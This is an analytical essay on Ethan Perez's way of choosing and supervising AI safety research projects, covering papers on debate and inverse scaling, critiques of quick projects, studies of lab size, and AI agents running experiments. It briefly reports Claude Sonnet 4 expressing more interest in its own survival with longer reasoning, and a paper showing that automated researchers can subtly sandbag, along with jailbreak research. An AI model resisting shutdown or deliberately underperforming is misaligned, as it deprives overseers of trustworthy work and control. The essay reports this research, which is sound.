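None of this gives a success rate for Perez. If 40 of a programme's 50 mentees write papers and Perez supervises five of the 50, anywhere from none to all of his five could be among the 40. The 2026 notice, which is for projects on AI security, doesn't list him as a possible mentor.

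### What three of the papers found

One of the best-known projects tested debate, the proposal that first drew Perez to AI safety. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two language models a story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between them. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

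With a debate, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Models acting as judges scored 76% with a debate and 48% without. The team also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated highest. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, although the change could have helped both sides equally or even favored the wrong one.

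The setup suited debate because the judge's only disadvantage was not having the text, which genuine quotations can partly make up for. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, later tested debate on a wider range of tasks at Google DeepMind. Debate again beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

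Several mentees from the first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program worked on a project about test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers a question. Models use more of it when they write out longer reasoning, which usually improves their answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning made the answers worse.

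Some of the tasks were very simple. In one, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and had to say how many fruits it had. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored the distractions but relied too much on a question's resemblance to familiar problems. In another task, models predicted students' grades, and they gave more weight to poor predictors when they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

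Perez posted the paper on LessWrong on 22 July 2025, about four months after the cohort's planned start. That is fast, but the models tested in the paper are already several generations old. Findings about what particular models do can go out of date within a year, although other researchers can run the same tests on newer models.

A project with negative results can also end in a paper. Anthropic's list of work with outside collaborators includes *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, which found that images designed to jailbreak one model rarely worked on others. That finding is useful to defenders. But because negative results can be published, a publication rate of 80% doesn't show how often projects achieve what they set out to do.

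### The charge that the projects are too easy

A commenter on the interview called Perez's way of choosing projects "a recipe for very mediocre projects", summarising it as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people are talking about. The commenter argued that such projects would reliably lead to publications but have almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would probably have done similar work and the results wouldn't change how people think about AI or build it.

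Other critics say the same about most alignment research. They compare it to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Suppose one newcomer studies how to find out what a model knows when the model could tamper with the evidence. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. A second newcomer picks an easier question, gets modest results and receives more funding. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easier questions, even if nobody decided that those questions mattered more.

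Perez's preference for quick results and the week-long trial could lead mentees to choose projects that are quick to test over more important ones. His two-page proposals offer some protection, because reviewers can reject an unimportant project. But reviewers can't recommend an important project they never see because the mentees didn't consider anything without a quick first test.

Perez was replying to this reader when he argued that promising agendas lack people to carry them out. He also told people who don't like his research to ignore his advice on choosing projects. He acknowledged that the bottom-up approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, though less so among machine learning researchers. He said he also works backward from important problems, as he did with sleeper agents. He thought he and the reader might disagree about what holds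 alignment back. If the field mainly lacks good ideas, more people running experiments will add little.

Perez's calls to other groups help him avoid duplicating their work. But he can learn from a call only what a group is doing now, and the critic's objection is mainly about work the group would have started six months later.

The other half of the objection, that the results don't change how anyone builds AI, is easier to check. According to his LessWrong profile, Perez helped develop constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block attempts to jailbreak a model. Anthropic began using them to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so this research changed a product. But Anthropic's own researchers did the work, on a topic Perez had chosen top-down, so although it is good evidence for his judgement, it is rather weak evidence that mentees' bottom-up projects change how AI is built.

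### Many quick projects or one deep one

Researchers doing deeper work may go for years without learning whether they are on the right track. *How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describes three weeks they spent in an early MATS cohort with John Wentworth, a more theoretical mentor. They spent the first week choosing a project, and settled on looking for a general way to turn intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into exact mathematical definitions. They hoped it would then work for concepts like agency and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Judging by the title, they seem to have regretted something about the choice. Three weeks is far too short to judge such an idea, and even a 12-week programme might end before the mentees had anything to show a funder.

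A new theory might need a decade to mature, so if powerful AI is only a few years away, companies are more likely to use research that fits the way they already build models. But work that fits today's models may be useless for the systems that people worry about most.

Speed and depth don't always conflict. The reader who doubted that failed experiments teach much thought the aim of trying many approaches was to find one deep insight that applies elsewhere. If so, a supervisor could keep the quick experiments and have every team work on different approaches to the same question. Perez's research is more spread out. His profile lists 14 posts about research results from November 2023 to July 2025, on subjects as different as jailbreaks, decision theory and the moral status of AI systems. This variety also has an advantage, because one mistaken assumption can't ruin all the projects.

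Perez makes an exception for more conceptual work, such as AI control and some research on model organisms, where the main question is often what would be worth demonstrating. If the aim is to influence policy, he would ask people who know policymakers well which demonstrations would interest them. He was less sure about new techniques. He first said that someone inventing one should think harder about which problem it solves, then decided that even they could start with a quick experiment.

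A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the two sides find it hard to settle the argument. Suppose ten quick projects would each produce one unit of value, but there is a 70% chance that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Together they add an expected 10 × 0.3 = 3 units. Suppose the same mentees could instead work on one deep problem that nobody else would solve, worth 100 units. The deep project is the better choice if its chance of success is 5%, for an expected 5 units, but not if the chance is 2%, for an expected 2 units. Nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart for a problem that no one has solved before.

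The calculation leaves out what mentees learn. A researcher who finishes a modest project may do much better work later, and the programmes exist partly for this reason. So it also matters whether people learn less when their supervisor has many other mentees.

### How mentees from large groups do later

The best large-scale evidence on this comes from university science. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, found that people who trained in large groups were less likely to stay in academia but did better if they stayed. Between the 1980s and 1995, the share who stayed was 38–48% lower for large groups, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

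In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), an earlier version of the study, Xing, Fan and colleagues used records of about 310,000 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each mentee, they counted everyone who had trained under the same mentor and graduated within five years before or after. They classed the top quarter of mentees by this count in each graduation year as coming from large groups and the bottom quarter as from small ones. Mentees "survived" if they trained at least one person of their own within 25 years.

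Because so many mentees from large groups leave, looking only at those who stay can be misleading. Suppose 50 of every 100 mentees from small groups stay and train four people each, while 30 of every 100 from large groups stay and train six each. Those who stay from large groups look more successful, but every 100 mentees from small groups train 200 new researchers, compared with 180 for large groups. Xing and colleagues found this kind of reversal in physics and neuroscience. In chemistry, mentees from large groups trained more people on average, even counting those who left.

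The researchers suspect that the mentor's attention is the reason. In large groups, mentees who stayed in academia had usually written more papers with their mentor than those who left, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Mentees whose mentors published more were also less likely to stay. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, blames competition for the mentor's time in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025).

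Causation could also run the other way, since mentors may choose to write papers with the people who already look most promising. Xing and colleagues compared mentees with similar publication records and similar mentors, but they couldn't compare the mentees' ambitions, and people who want a job in industry may prefer large groups.

The definition of survival fits Perez's mentees badly. John Hughes now does AI control research at Anthropic, which is the kind of result the programmes are meant to produce, but he would count as a dropout under the study's definition unless he trained researchers of his own. Perez also supervises people for months, whereas a PhD takes years. The finding about attention is more relevant, because a mentee who meets Perez one-on-one once every four weeks is also competing for his time.

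A large group doesn't have to depend on one busy person. NERDS (2025), the Copenhagen research group that hosted Xing as a visiting student, is fairly large but has several mentors, none of whom is too busy. The megastream could work the same way if its co-mentors are less overloaded than the primary mentor.

### When AI agents run the experiments

Perez was already automating research in 2024. When he saw people doing a task by hand, he wanted them to try it with a language model first. Coding agents can now write and run many of the experiments he used to give mentees, which weakens his reply to his critics. If a good agenda lacks people to carry it out, agents can do some of the work, but anyone else with the same idea can use agents too. In the calculation above, if the chance that someone else would soon do each quick project rises from 70% to 95%, the ten projects together add only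 half a unit.

But agents also make some harder projects practical. Perez avoids projects that need a month of preparation, and much of that month typically goes into writing code. If an agent can do the coding for a project in two days, he no longer has that reason to avoid it. Agents help less when the difficulty is that nobody knows what to test.

Checking the results also takes more of the supervisor's time. Suppose 10% of ideas work, and a quick test passes 80% of those and 10% of the ideas that don't work. A team that tests 20 ideas will have about three apparent successes to examine. With agents, the same team might test 200 ideas and have 34 apparent successes, 18 of them false. The weekly meeting is still an hour long, so the mentees would have to find most of the false ones themselves.

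An agent might also do poor work on purpose. In March 2025, Perez posted *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, which showed that a model can deliberately underperform on research tasks in ways that are hard to notice. A mentee who relies on agents would need to check for this as well as for ordinary bugs.

Mentees with good agents would probably learn less from writing code than from proposing several experiments, predicting the results and explaining to Perez which one to run next.
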